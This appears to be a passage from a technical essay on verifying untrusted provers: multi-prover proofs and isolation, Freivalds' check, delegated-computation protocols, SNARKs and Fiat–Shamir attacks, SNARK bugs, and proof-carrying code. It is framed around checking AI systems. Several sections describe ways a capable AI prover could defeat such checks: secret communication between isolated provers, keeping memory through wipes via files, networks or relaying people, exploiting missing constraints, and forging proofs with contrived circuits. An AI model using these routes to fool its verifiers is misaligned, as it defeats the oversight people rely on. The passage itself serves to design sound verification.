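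Suppose the provers committed to 0 with s = 1 and now want to reveal a 1 instead. If the coin was 0, the verifier holds the number 1, and the second prover must claim s = 0. If the coin was 1, the verifier holds 2, and the second prover must claim s = 2. The second prover never saw the coin, so it succeeds half the time, and n repetitions cut its chance to 2⁻ⁿ. If the first prover could tell it the result of each coin, the pair could change the bit at will.

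Isolation also widens the range of claims a verifier can check. Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of exactly the claims in NEXP, the class whose certificates may be exponentially long. The verifier can't read such a certificate in full, so it asks about a few entries. A single prover could adapt each answer to the questions before it. The verifier therefore puts all its questions to the first prover, repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second, and compares the two answers. Because the second prover has heard only that question, its possible answers form a fixed table. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table on one of them, the verifier detects the mismatch with probability 1/100. Over a thousand such runs, the probability that the first prover escapes detection is about 4 in 100,000.

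If the provers can talk during a run, they can do anything a single prover could. The verifier can then rely only on protocols that are sound against one prover, and the class of problems it can check shrinks from NEXP to PSPACE. (Nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP, but Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser say in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that most theorists believe it.) Babai and colleagues' construction requires isolation only during each run, so the provers can safely talk between runs.

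Preventing provers from communicating does not make simultaneous runs behave like independent ones, because a prover that receives several questions together can let its answer to one depend on the others. Fortnow and colleagues assumed otherwise in an earlier version of their paper. They later found the error and withdrew the proofs of two results.

### Enforcing separation with a clock

These proofs remained mostly theoretical for decades because the known protocols required sending too much data. In *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP*, Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues (2019) reduced each prover's answer to two digits, each with three possible values. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) simplified that protocol and ran it at the University of Geneva.

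Their provers claimed to have coloured the 588 points of a graph with three colours so that each of its 1,097 lines joined points of different colours. The provers agreed beforehand on two labels for each point that added up to its colour, again taking the remainder after division by 3. In each round, each of two verifiers named a line to the prover beside it and asked for either the first or the second label at both ends. When the verifiers named the same line and asked for different labels, they could add the answers and check that the ends had different colours. When they asked for the same label at a shared point, the answers had to match. A prover that knew the other's question could adjust its labels to pass either test, even if the graph had no such colouring.

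In one version, the two verifier-prover pairs stood 60 metres apart. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to cover that distance, and each round took at most 192, so neither prover's answer could depend on the question put to the other. The margin of 8 nanoseconds is one tick of the clock on the provers' circuit boards. In the other version, the pairs were 390 metres apart, which light covers in 1,300 nanoseconds, and the answers came within 840. Half a million rounds took one or two seconds. After that many rounds, provers without quantum resources have a chance of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of passing with a false claim.

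The verifiers have to trust special relativity, their own clocks and positions, and the randomness of their questions. They do not need to inspect the provers for a hidden radio. But the method suits only provers that answer extremely fast, as these did by looking up stored numbers. Two AI models that each took one second to reply would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the Moon.

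Provers kept far apart can still share entangled particles. Measuring these particles cannot send a message, but the results can be correlated in ways that shared random numbers cannot reproduce. Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether their protocol was sound against provers who share entanglement. A variant with a third prover has been proved sound, but it would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would take more than 100,000 years at the speed of their experiment. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) has since introduced a different protocol and proved it sound against quantum provers.

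Entanglement also changes which claims the provers can establish. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved in *MIP\*=RE* that it enlarges the class from NEXP to RE, the class of claims that a computer with unlimited time would eventually confirm if they were true. For example, if a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that. Two entangled provers can establish every true claim of this kind, which no single prover can do. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that although entanglement gives possible cheats an extra resource, it also lets the verifier set the provers harder tasks.

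The answer depends on how one models the entanglement. In another standard model, according to *MIPco=coRE* (2025), the class consists of the claims that a computer would eventually refute if they were false, such as the claim that a program never halts. *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) shows that a computer can always settle the corresponding problem when the entanglement has a certain kind of noise. The provers cannot exchange messages in any of these models, so the theorems depend on what entanglement the provers share as well as on their being unable to communicate.

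### Checking a program that remembers

A prover can also pass information to itself by remembering earlier questions. This matters for program checking, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced in 1989. No general method can decide whether a program is correct on every input, so they proposed checking one answer at a time. A checker receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker should accept P(x) with probability at least 2/3. If P(x) is wrong, the checker should accept it with probability below 1/3. If P(x) is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject, so the user can't conclude from acceptance that P is correct on every input. Arora and Barak credit this work with prompting the discovery of the interactive proof for the permanent.

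Some checkers are interactive proofs with the program as the prover. For example, a checker can use the graph protocol to test a program's answer that two graphs are not isomorphic. That protocol is sound against any single prover, so keeping a record of the questions doesn't help a faulty program pass the test.

The general definition is weaker, because it treats the program as a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input whatever has happened before. Consider a program that is supposed to multiply by 7 in the field of 101 numbers, and returns 36 for the input 5 when the right answer is 35. A checker can pick a random number, say 20, ask for the outputs at 25 and 20, and subtract. If 5 is the program's only error, it returns 74 and 39, whose difference of 35 exposes the mistake. A program that has kept a record can work out that 25 − 20 = 5 and return 38 for the input 20,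 so that the difference is 36. (A full checker also needs tests for programs that are wrong on many inputs, but this one is enough to show the problem.)

Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992), in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, wanted checkers that still work when hardware faults develop over time or when running a program on one input affects its later behaviour. They started from the known result that a verifier can check the same class of claims with several isolated provers, with one prover whose answers are all fixed in advance, or with one prover whose memory is wiped after every question.

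They then prove that the wipe need not be perfect. A prover that keeps s bits through each of t wipes is at most 2ˢᵗ times as likely to succeed as one that keeps nothing. For example, keeping one byte through each of ten wipes could raise a protocol's error probability by a factor of at most 2⁸⁰, from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 4 in 10¹⁵.

This kind of isolation is more practical for AI than placing two models far apart, because an operator can restart a model from the same saved state before each question. The bound then applies if the model has no other way to keep information, such as a writable file, a network connection or a person who relays messages.

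### Harm to anyone else

Soundness protects the verifier from accepting a false claim, and zero knowledge protects an honest prover's secrets from the verifier. Neither definition covers harm to anyone else. The theory treats a prover as a function from messages to messages, so two machines that compute the same function count as the same prover. Every theorem about a machine that sits idle between questions therefore also holds for one that gives the same answers but uses its network connection to empty a stranger's bank account.

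The physical tests of isolation have the same limit. In the 60-metre version of the Geneva experiment, the 200-nanosecond deadline restricted what could influence an answer before it reached the verifier, but not what else a prover could transmit or to whom.

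## Checking computations done by an untrusted machine

In Shamir's theorem, even an honest prover may need exponential time. A customer who rents computing power has a more ordinary problem, which is to check the supplier's answer with much less work than computing it again. The customer could compute the answer, given enough time or a big enough machine.

As Walfish and Blumberg point out, the verifier has to know the program. If the program is a neural network with particular weights, a proof shows that this network gives a certain answer to a question, but not that the answer is good.

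### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method of multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. If a prover claims that AB = C, the verifier can do the following:

1. Draw a column r of n random numbers.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
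3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two columns match.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n². For n = 10,000 that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last number is 51. Suppose the verifier draws r = (3, 10). Then Br is (75, 101) and A(Br) is (277, 629), whereas Cr is (277, 639), so the verifier rejects. (For matrices this small the check takes 12 multiplications and recomputing takes 8. The check starts to pay at n = 4.)

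If C is wrong, some row d of AB − C has a nonzero entry dⱼ. The check misses the error in this row only if d₁r₁ + … + dₙrₙ = 0. Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of rⱼ makes this sum zero. If the verifier draws each number from a million possible values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most one in a million, and two independent checks reduce this bound to one in a trillion.

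The check is sound against every prover, and an honest prover does no work beyond the multiplication. The random draws must stay secret until the verifier receives C. A prover that knew r would be (3, 10) could change the second row of C to (53, 47), and the two columns would match.

Freivalds' check works because the verifier can multiply AB by a column vector without first computing AB. Most programs have no known shortcut of this kind.

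### Layer by layer

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) gave a method for a much wider range of computations in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, the full version of a 2008 paper. An ordinary computer can act as the honest prover in their protocol, whereas in earlier protocols the honest prover might need more than polynomial time even to prove the result of an easy computation.

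The method treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates are arranged in layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top, and each layer takes its numbers from the one below. The verifier starts with the prover's claim about the output and works downwards. At each step it replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer below, until it reaches the inputs, which it knows.

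For example, suppose a circuit has the inputs 3, 2, 4 and 5. The middle layer computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, and the top gate adds these to get 26. The example exchange below uses ordinary whole numbers for simplicity.

The prover encodes the middle layer as the polynomial 6 + 14X, a line that equals 6 at X = 0 and 20 at X = 1. The verifier checks that these two values add up to the claimed output, 26. It then draws a random number, say 3, and computes the line's value there, which is 48. This reduces the claim about the output to the claim that the middle layer's line equals 48 at X = 3.

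The inputs also define a polynomial, W(X, Y) = 3 + X − Y + 2XY, which takes the values 3, 2, 4 and 5 when X and Y are 0 or 1. The middle line's value at 3 is −2 times the first product plus 3 times the second, so the prover has to show that −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 = 48. The weights −2 and 3 are the values of 5X − 2 at 0 and 1. The verifier can therefore run a sumcheck on

(5X − 2) × W(X, 0) × W(X, 1).

The prover multiplies this out and sends 15X³ + 49X² + 8X − 12. Its values at 0 and 1 are −12 and 60, which add up to 48. The verifier draws 2, where the polynomial equals 320. It computes W(2, 0) = 5 and W(2, 1) = 8 from the inputs, finds that 8 × 5 × 8 = 320, and accepts.

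If the bottom row held the results of further gates, the verifier could not work out those last two values, so the prover would have to supply 5 and 8. To merge these two claims into one, the prover would send 5 + 3T as the values of W along the line through the two points. The verifier would check that this gives 5 at T = 0 and 8 at T = 1, draw a number such as 4, and continue down the circuit with the single claim that W(2, 4) = 17.

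A prover that claims the output is 27 cannot send 6 + 14X, because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 26, so it has to send a different line. As in any sumcheck over a large field, the verifier's random draw then almost certainly leaves the prover with a false claim, here about the middle layer. The same happens at every layer below, until the prover is committed to a false claim about the inputs.

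The wires in the example follow a regular pattern. In general, the sum at each layer runs over all pairs of gates in the layer below, and each term includes a factor that is 1 if the pair feeds a given gate and 0 otherwise.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in S. The verifier's running time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and the communication is d multiplied by a polynomial in log S. The theorem allows an error probability of 1/2, but repeating the protocol reduces it.

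How much work the verifier saves thus depends on how well the computation runs in parallel. A circuit that adds up a million numbers in pairs has about a million gates but only 20 layers. If each of a million steps needs the result of the one before, the circuit has a million layers, and checking the computation saves the verifier no work over running it.

The verifier also has to know how the gates are connected without reading the whole circuit. When a program with very little memory can generate the circuit, the verifier can ask the prover about the connections and make it prove its answers with a version of the same protocol. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can prepare in advance, which takes about as much computation as running the circuit once. It can use the results in only one exchange, because reusing them would compromise soundness.

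Like Freivalds' check, the protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

### From a conversation to a certificate

The 2008 protocol requires the prover to interact separately with every verifier, and the interaction gets longer as the circuit gets deeper. *Succinct arguments* rely on cryptography to avoid most of this interaction. Joe Kilian described the first general one in 1992.

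Kilian's prover runs the computation and encodes a record of it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a string that the verifier can test by reading it at a few random places. According to Walfish and Blumberg, the best encodings need only three randomly chosen bits per test. But the string is too long to send, and if the prover only answered questions about it, the prover could make up each answer to suit the question.

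The prover therefore makes a *commitment* to the string using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest, typically of 256 bits. The prover hashes each entry of the string, then repeatedly hashes the resulting digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier.

The verifier sends its random challenge, which lists the entries to reveal, only after it has received the root. For each entry, the prover sends the entry itself and the neighbouring digests on the path up to the root, so that the verifier can recompute the root and compare it with the one it received. With a million entries, the path has 20 digests and takes up 640 bytes. To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would need a *collision*, two different pieces of data with the same digest.

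The verifier contributes only randomness to this exchange. Silvio Micali showed in 1994 that the prover can supply this too, using a method Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. In the *Fiat–Shamir* step, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the digest as the verifier's challenge. The prover cannot choose a challenge first and then write a message to fit, because any change to the message changes the digest unpredictably. The exchange becomes a certificate that anyone can check by recomputing the hashes.

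Pinocchio, a system from 2013, hides the questions instead. Somebody encrypts a set of questions once for each program, and the prover answers them without being able to tell what they are. The same encrypted questions work for every later input, but whoever prepares them must destroy the secret numbers used to do so. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that anyone who knows the secret in such a setup can forge proofs.

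Such systems are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". In many recent ones, the prover commits to polynomials that encode the computation, takes part in a public-coin protocol that tests them at random points, and uses Fiat–Shamir to generate those points.

### What the proofs cost

In their 2015 survey, Walfish and Blumberg used several of these systems to check the product of two 128 × 128 matrices of 64-bit numbers, all on the same type of processor. Computing the product locally took 103 milliseconds with full precision, or 3.5 milliseconds with the processor's ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Most of the systems also needed setup time, which the verifier could make up only by checking many products.

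| System | Approach | Verifier's time per product | Products needed to beat 103 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 2008 protocol, refined | 36 ms | 1 |
| Thaler | 2008 protocol, specialised further | 12 ms | 1 |
| Zaatar | Commitment | 26 ms | Thousands |
| Ginger | Commitment | 14 ms | 980,000 |
| Pinocchio | Hidden questions | 10 ms | Thousands |
| TinyRAM | Hidden questions, general processor | 10 ms (extrapolated) | 265 million |

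None of them beat the floating-point time at this size. Ginger's setup took about a day of processor time, and TinyRAM's would have taken about nine months. Where a special check exists, it is a much better choice than a general proof system. Freivalds' check, for example, needs about a fortieth as many multiplications as recomputing, so it should take only 2 or 3 milliseconds at full precision.

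The honest prover had much more work to do. In Thaler's version, which suited only a few kinds of program, it did 10 to 100 times as much work as the plain computation required. For the general systems, the factor was several orders of magnitude higher. The survey described them as "basically toys" but predicted real applications within a few years.

Those applications came mostly from blockchains. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and each of its validators, the computers that keep its shared record, runs every transaction in the block. If a block came with a proof that its transactions lead from the record's old state to the new one, validators could check the proof instead. The usual tool is a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, which proves that a program compiled for a standard processor ran correctly, so the programmer does not have to design a circuit.

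Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement, reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45. The proving systems could prove 99 per cent of blocks in under 10 seconds on the foundation's target hardware. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports proving 99.7 per cent of blocks in under 12 seconds on 16 high-end graphics cards. The company Axiom says that a preview release of its OpenVM system proves blocks as fast as Ethereum produces them on four such cards, with proofs of less than 300 kilobytes. According to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026), the company ZKsync says it proved 7,200 consecutive blocks, a full day's worth, on a single card, 99 per cent of them in under 10 seconds.

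These systems differ in hardware and in how hard their proofs are to forge, so ranking them by time would be unfair. The times do show that proving long runs of ordinary software has become practical, which it was not in 2015. Proving still takes much more computation than running the software, since one processor can execute a typical block in well under a second.

Validators do not yet have to rely on these proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial on an Ethereum test network. The trial had produced more than 36,000 proofs on 16 cards, but validators still ran the blocks themselves.

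### When the prover's ability matters

Freivalds' check and the 2008 protocol have statistical soundness, but arguments have only computational soundness. Arguments are sound only if the prover's computing power is limited, because convincing proofs of false claims exist. There are far more possible records than 256-bit digests, so many records must share a root. A prover that found two suitable records with the same root could answer each question from whichever one helped it more.

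Finding any collision in a good 256-bit hash function by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10¹⁸ attempts a second, that is roughly ten trillion years. Faster hardware makes little difference, but a mathematical insight into the hash function might make it practical to find collisions. Nobody has proved that no such insight exists. A general proof that collisions are hard to find would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

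The Fiat–Shamir step also lets a cheating prover retry in private. In a conversation, a prover that gets an unlucky challenge is caught, but when the challenge comes from a hash, the prover can discard the attempt, alter its message slightly and hash again. In the earlier sumcheck example with 101 numbers, a false first polynomial could agree with the true one at three points. A prover using Fiat–Shamir would need about 34 attempts on average to hit one of them, which takes a computer well under a millisecond. An error probability of one in a million may be acceptable for a conversation, but it would let a forger produce a false certificate in about a million attempts.

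Designers therefore measure the security of arguments in bits, where b bits means that the best known forgery takes about 2ᵇ steps. This number can fall even if the system doesn't change. Many zkVMs were fast partly because they relied on unproved conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, which encode data as values of a polynomial. Crites and Stewart (2025) proved several of these conjectures false in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Kadianakis writes that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, in which case a forgery would take about a million times fewer steps.

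The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking for security that does not depend on such conjectures, with targets of 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. Axiom rates its own system at 100 bits. A system that meets these targets can still depend on its hash function. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews related open questions, whose answers determine how short and fast such proofs can safely be.

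Arguments may still be worth using when the prover might be very capable, because they are shorter and need less interaction than statistically sound proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends these protocols to computations that consult human judgement, and gives both statistically and computationally sound versions. The number of rounds in its statistically sound protocols grows with the depth of the circuit, but one of its computationally sound protocols needs only a constant number.

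### An attack on Fiat–Shamir

Proofs that Fiat–Shamir is secure usually treat the hash function as completely random, but real hash functions are fixed programs. Goldwasser and colleagues already called it highly questionable whether any real function could replace the ideal one in general. But researchers had designed all the protocols known to fail specifically so that they would fail, so the problem seemed remote from practice.

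*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard argument, based on the 2008 protocol, that had been widely studied and used in practice. For any hash function the designer chooses, there is a circuit for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false result. Given any circuit and any output, the attacker can also build a second circuit that computes the same function, together with an accepted proof that it gives the chosen output. Testing the second circuit on every possible input would reveal nothing wrong with it.

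The difficulty arises because a circuit can compute a hash function. It cannot compute the result of a future coin toss, so the interactive protocol remains sound.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting as theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That seems reasonable when the verifier writes the program, since the attacker then cannot contrive the circuit. It is less reassuring if an AI system both writes a program and proves what the program outputs, because the party with a motive to cheat then chooses the circuit.

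Someone who wants to check the work of one AI system may not need Fiat–Shamir, because they can send random challenges to the prover themselves, though this takes a few more messages. Blockchains use Fiat–Shamir because thousands of computers have to check the same proof at different times.

### Assumptions that AI systems now test

An assumption that a problem is hard becomes more credible when many able people try to solve it and fail. AI systems are now used in these attempts too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

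On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST. The statement does not name the algorithms, so we cannot infer from it that any particular argument system is unsafe. But it shows that AI systems are now testing cryptographic assumptions and that some of them fail.

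Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An argument that relied on an assumption with such a weakness would never have been sound against a prover that knew about it, even if no forgery had been found for years. The verifier's checks would not reveal a forgery, because the forged proof would pass them.

The two companies are withholding their methods for good reason, but people who rely on a cryptographic assumption may therefore not know the best attack on it. If the prover is one of the most capable AI systems, it may know more about the strength of the cryptography than the verifier does. This advantage would not help it cheat in a statistically sound protocol.

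### Mistakes in the equations

A proof system also needs a correct description of the computation. SNARKs express a program as constraints (equations over a finite field), and a missing constraint lets the prover choose a value that the program should have determined.

Suppose a program multiplies the positive square root of 9 by 5, giving 15. A programmer might write this as two constraints, s² = 9 and y = 5s. In the integers modulo 101, s = 3 satisfies the first constraint, but so does s = 98, since 98² leaves remainder 9 when divided by 101. With s = 98, y is 86. Even a flawless proof system would accept 86 as the program's output, because the constraints allow it. Adding a constraint that s must be at most 50 removes the error. Running the program would never reveal the problem, because an honest prover always uses s = 3.

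Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported in SNARK systems between 2018 and 2024, drawing on security audits, public disclosures and bug trackers. Of these, 124 could let a prover get a false claim accepted, 14 affected completeness, and 3 could reveal information that the proof was meant to hide. The circuits contained 99 of the vulnerabilities, 95 of them caused by too few constraints. Another 23 were in the software for the proof system itself, 13 in the applications around it and 6 in compilers.

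These counts cover only flaws that somebody found and reported, so they do not give a failure rate. Nobody had demonstrated a working attack for many of them, and the survey found no publicly disclosed case of criminals exploiting one. Exploitation could be hard to detect, because a forged proof looks like any other accepted proof.

The more recent zkVMs spare most programmers from writing constraints, but somebody still has to write them for each instruction of the processor. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs automatically and found eleven bugs in three of them. One of the bugs earned a $50,000 bounty, although auditors had already examined the system. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading production systems and found 14 more bugs, which the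 developers have since fixed. The newer tool detected 25 of 37 previously known bugs, and the earlier tool detected 5. Since the newer tool missed about a third of the known bugs, it has probably missed some unknown ones too.

A flaw of this kind helps only a prover that finds it. So in practice, even the security of a protocol with statistical soundness can depend on the prover's inability to find flaws, once the protocol is implemented as software and equations. An AI system that is good at finding bugs would be a more dangerous prover than the people these systems have faced so far, even if the cryptography held. Chaliasos and colleagues note that some blockchain systems limit the danger by accepting proofs only from approved provers. Those systems again rely on the prover being trustworthy, which soundness was supposed to make unnecessary.

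## Proof-carrying code and what its experiments measured

A SNARK shows that a program known to the verifier produced a certain output. With proof-carrying code, the verifier receives the program itself from the prover and, before running it, must determine what it might do. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the verifier is an operating system's kernel, or host, and the prover is the code's producer. An application can run faster if it places a small piece of its own code inside the kernel, but a faulty instruction there can crash the whole machine or overwrite another user's data.

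### From safety policy to running program

The scheme works as follows:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a *precondition*, which describes the state in which the host promises to start the code, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the *safety predicate*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
2. The producer writes a program, computes its safety predicate, finds a proof of it, and sends the program and the proof together.
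3. The host computes the safety predicate again from the code it has received, and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code.

The host has to compute the formula itself. Otherwise, a producer could attach a proof about a harmless program to a harmful one.

Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor, the *abstract machine*. It behaves like the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time, except that it checks every memory access against the policy and gets stuck if the policy forbids it. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such checks, but they are unnecessary for a program that would always pass them.

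Their safety theorem guarantees that a program never gets stuck on this machine if its safety predicate has a proof and the host starts it in a state that satisfies the precondition. The exchange uses no randomness or cryptography, so the error probability is zero against every producer, provided the trusted base works.

The host checks a proof much as a compiler checks the types in a program. A proof rule resembles a function. For example, the rule for "and" takes a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns a proof of "P and Q". A type-checker rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number, and the same kind of algorithm can reject a proof that passes a proof of P to a rule expecting a proof of Q. The whole proof is an expression built from these rules, and it is valid if its type is "proof of the safety predicate". Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C,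 and they remark that programmers who distrust it can easily write their own.

### A seven-line example

Suppose the kernel keeps a table with one entry per user. Each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. Users may read both words of their own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets users install code that works on their entry, and starts that code with the tag's address in register r0.

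Write rd(a) for "the program may read address a", wr(a) for "the program may write to address a", and m(a) for the contents of address a. The precondition then has four parts:

- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value
- rd(r0)
- rd(r0 + 8)
- if m(r0) ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)

Necula and Lee's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. They deliberately made the program slightly awkward to show that low-level optimisations do not hinder a proof. For example, it loads the data word before checking whether the word will be needed, because this suits the Alpha's pipeline. It also reuses r0 for the data after copying the address it needs into r1.

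The host computes the safety predicate by working backwards from the last line. At each line, it writes down what must be true for the rest of the program to run safely:

| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r0 + 8 − 8); if m(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | r0 := m(r0 + 8) | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r1 − 8); if m(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
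| 3 | r2 := m(r1 − 8) | rd(r1 − 8); if m(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 6 | m(r1) := r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

Line 6 writes to the address in r1, so the program must have permission to write there. Line 5 skips the write when r2 is zero, so the program needs that permission only when r2 is not zero. Line 3 loads the contents of address r1 − 8 into r2, so the host replaces r2 with m(r1 − 8) in the condition and adds that the program must be allowed to read that address. The host handles the remaining lines in the same way.

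The safety predicate states that, for every value of r0 and all possible memory contents, the precondition implies the condition at line 1. That condition has three parts, which the proof covers in turn.

The precondition already contains rd(r0 + 8).

Deriving rd(r0 + 8 − 8) from rd(r0) requires proving that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Because the Alpha's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, the policy's rule for cancelling the two eights applies only to a value between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. The precondition guarantees that r0 holds such a value.

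The same equation turns the last part into "if m(r0) ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)", which is also in the precondition. That completes the proof, which the host checked in 1.4 milliseconds.

If the producer left out line 5, the program would write to the data word regardless of the tag. The condition at line 1 would then include wr(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The precondition permits this write only when the tag is not zero, so the new safety predicate would be false and, if the rules are sound, would have no proof.

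### What happens to altered code

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program on its way to the host and changes line 6 to write eight bytes further on, over the tag of the next user's entry. The host computes a new safety predicate, which contains wr(r0 + 16). The old proof doesn't match the new predicate, and no proof of the new predicate exists, so the host rejects the program. If the attacker changes the proof instead, the result is usually invalid or proves some other formula, and the host rejects that too. Otherwise, it is a different valid proof of the same predicate, which does no harm.

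The host does accept some altered programs. Suppose the attacker changes line 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1. The condition at line 4 does not mention r0, so the safety predicate stays the same and the original proof still proves it. The host accepts the program, which then puts the wrong number in the user's data word. This does not violate the policy, which restricts where the program may write but not what it writes there.

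Necula and Lee call their programs "tamper-proof" only in the sense that tampering cannot break the policy, so the host may still run altered code. A digital signature would have caught the change to line 4, but as they point out, anybody can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### Four packet filters

The main experiment in Necula and Lee's paper, which won a best paper award at a 1996 operating systems conference, concerned packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that checks each packet arriving from the network to determine whether an application should receive it. It runs very often, so speed matters, and it runs fastest inside the kernel.

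The safety policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter could jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the Alpha's assembly language:

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Code and proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
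| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code, and checking the largest one used 25 kilobytes of memory.

Necula and Lee ran the filters on a 175-MHz Alpha, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon. They compared proof-carrying code with three other ways of running untrusted filters safely.

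The BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the standard method at the time, interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks each memory access as it happens. BPF filters took about ten times as long per packet as the proof-carrying ones.

*Software fault isolation* adds instructions to a program that keep its memory accesses within bounds. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25 per cent faster.

The third method was to write the filters in the safe part of Modula-3, a programming language whose compiler inserts checks where it can't rule out an error. Necula's 1997 follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that the proof-carrying filters ran twice as fast as the Modula-3 ones.

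The host has to check a proof before it can run a proof-carrying filter, which delays the start. The proof-carrying version of filter 4 made up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with the BPF version, 10,500 compared with the Modula-3 version and 28,000 compared with the fault-isolation version. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about 28 seconds. These figures imply that the proof-carrying version saved about 1.4 microseconds per packet against BPF, 0.16 against Modula-3 and 0.06 against fault isolation.

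The comparison with fault isolation best shows how much the proof itself helped, because Necula and Lee added the run-time checks to the same handwritten code. The two versions did follow slightly different rules, since the fault-isolation filters could read the whole 2,048-byte block of memory around a packet. The other two comparisons also measure the advantage of careful handwritten assembly code over an interpreter or a 1990s compiler. Part of the gap with Modula-3 still came from the proofs. The precondition stated that every packet was at least 64 bytes long, but the programmers had no way to give the Modula-3 compiler this information, so it kept checks that the proof-carrying filters did not need.

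These measurements of overhead show that an honest producer could satisfy the host efficiently, at least for small programs. They provide no evidence about soundness, because a checker that accepted every program without examining its proof would have run faster. The case for soundness rests on the safety theorem and on the quality of the checker, the axioms and the model of the processor.

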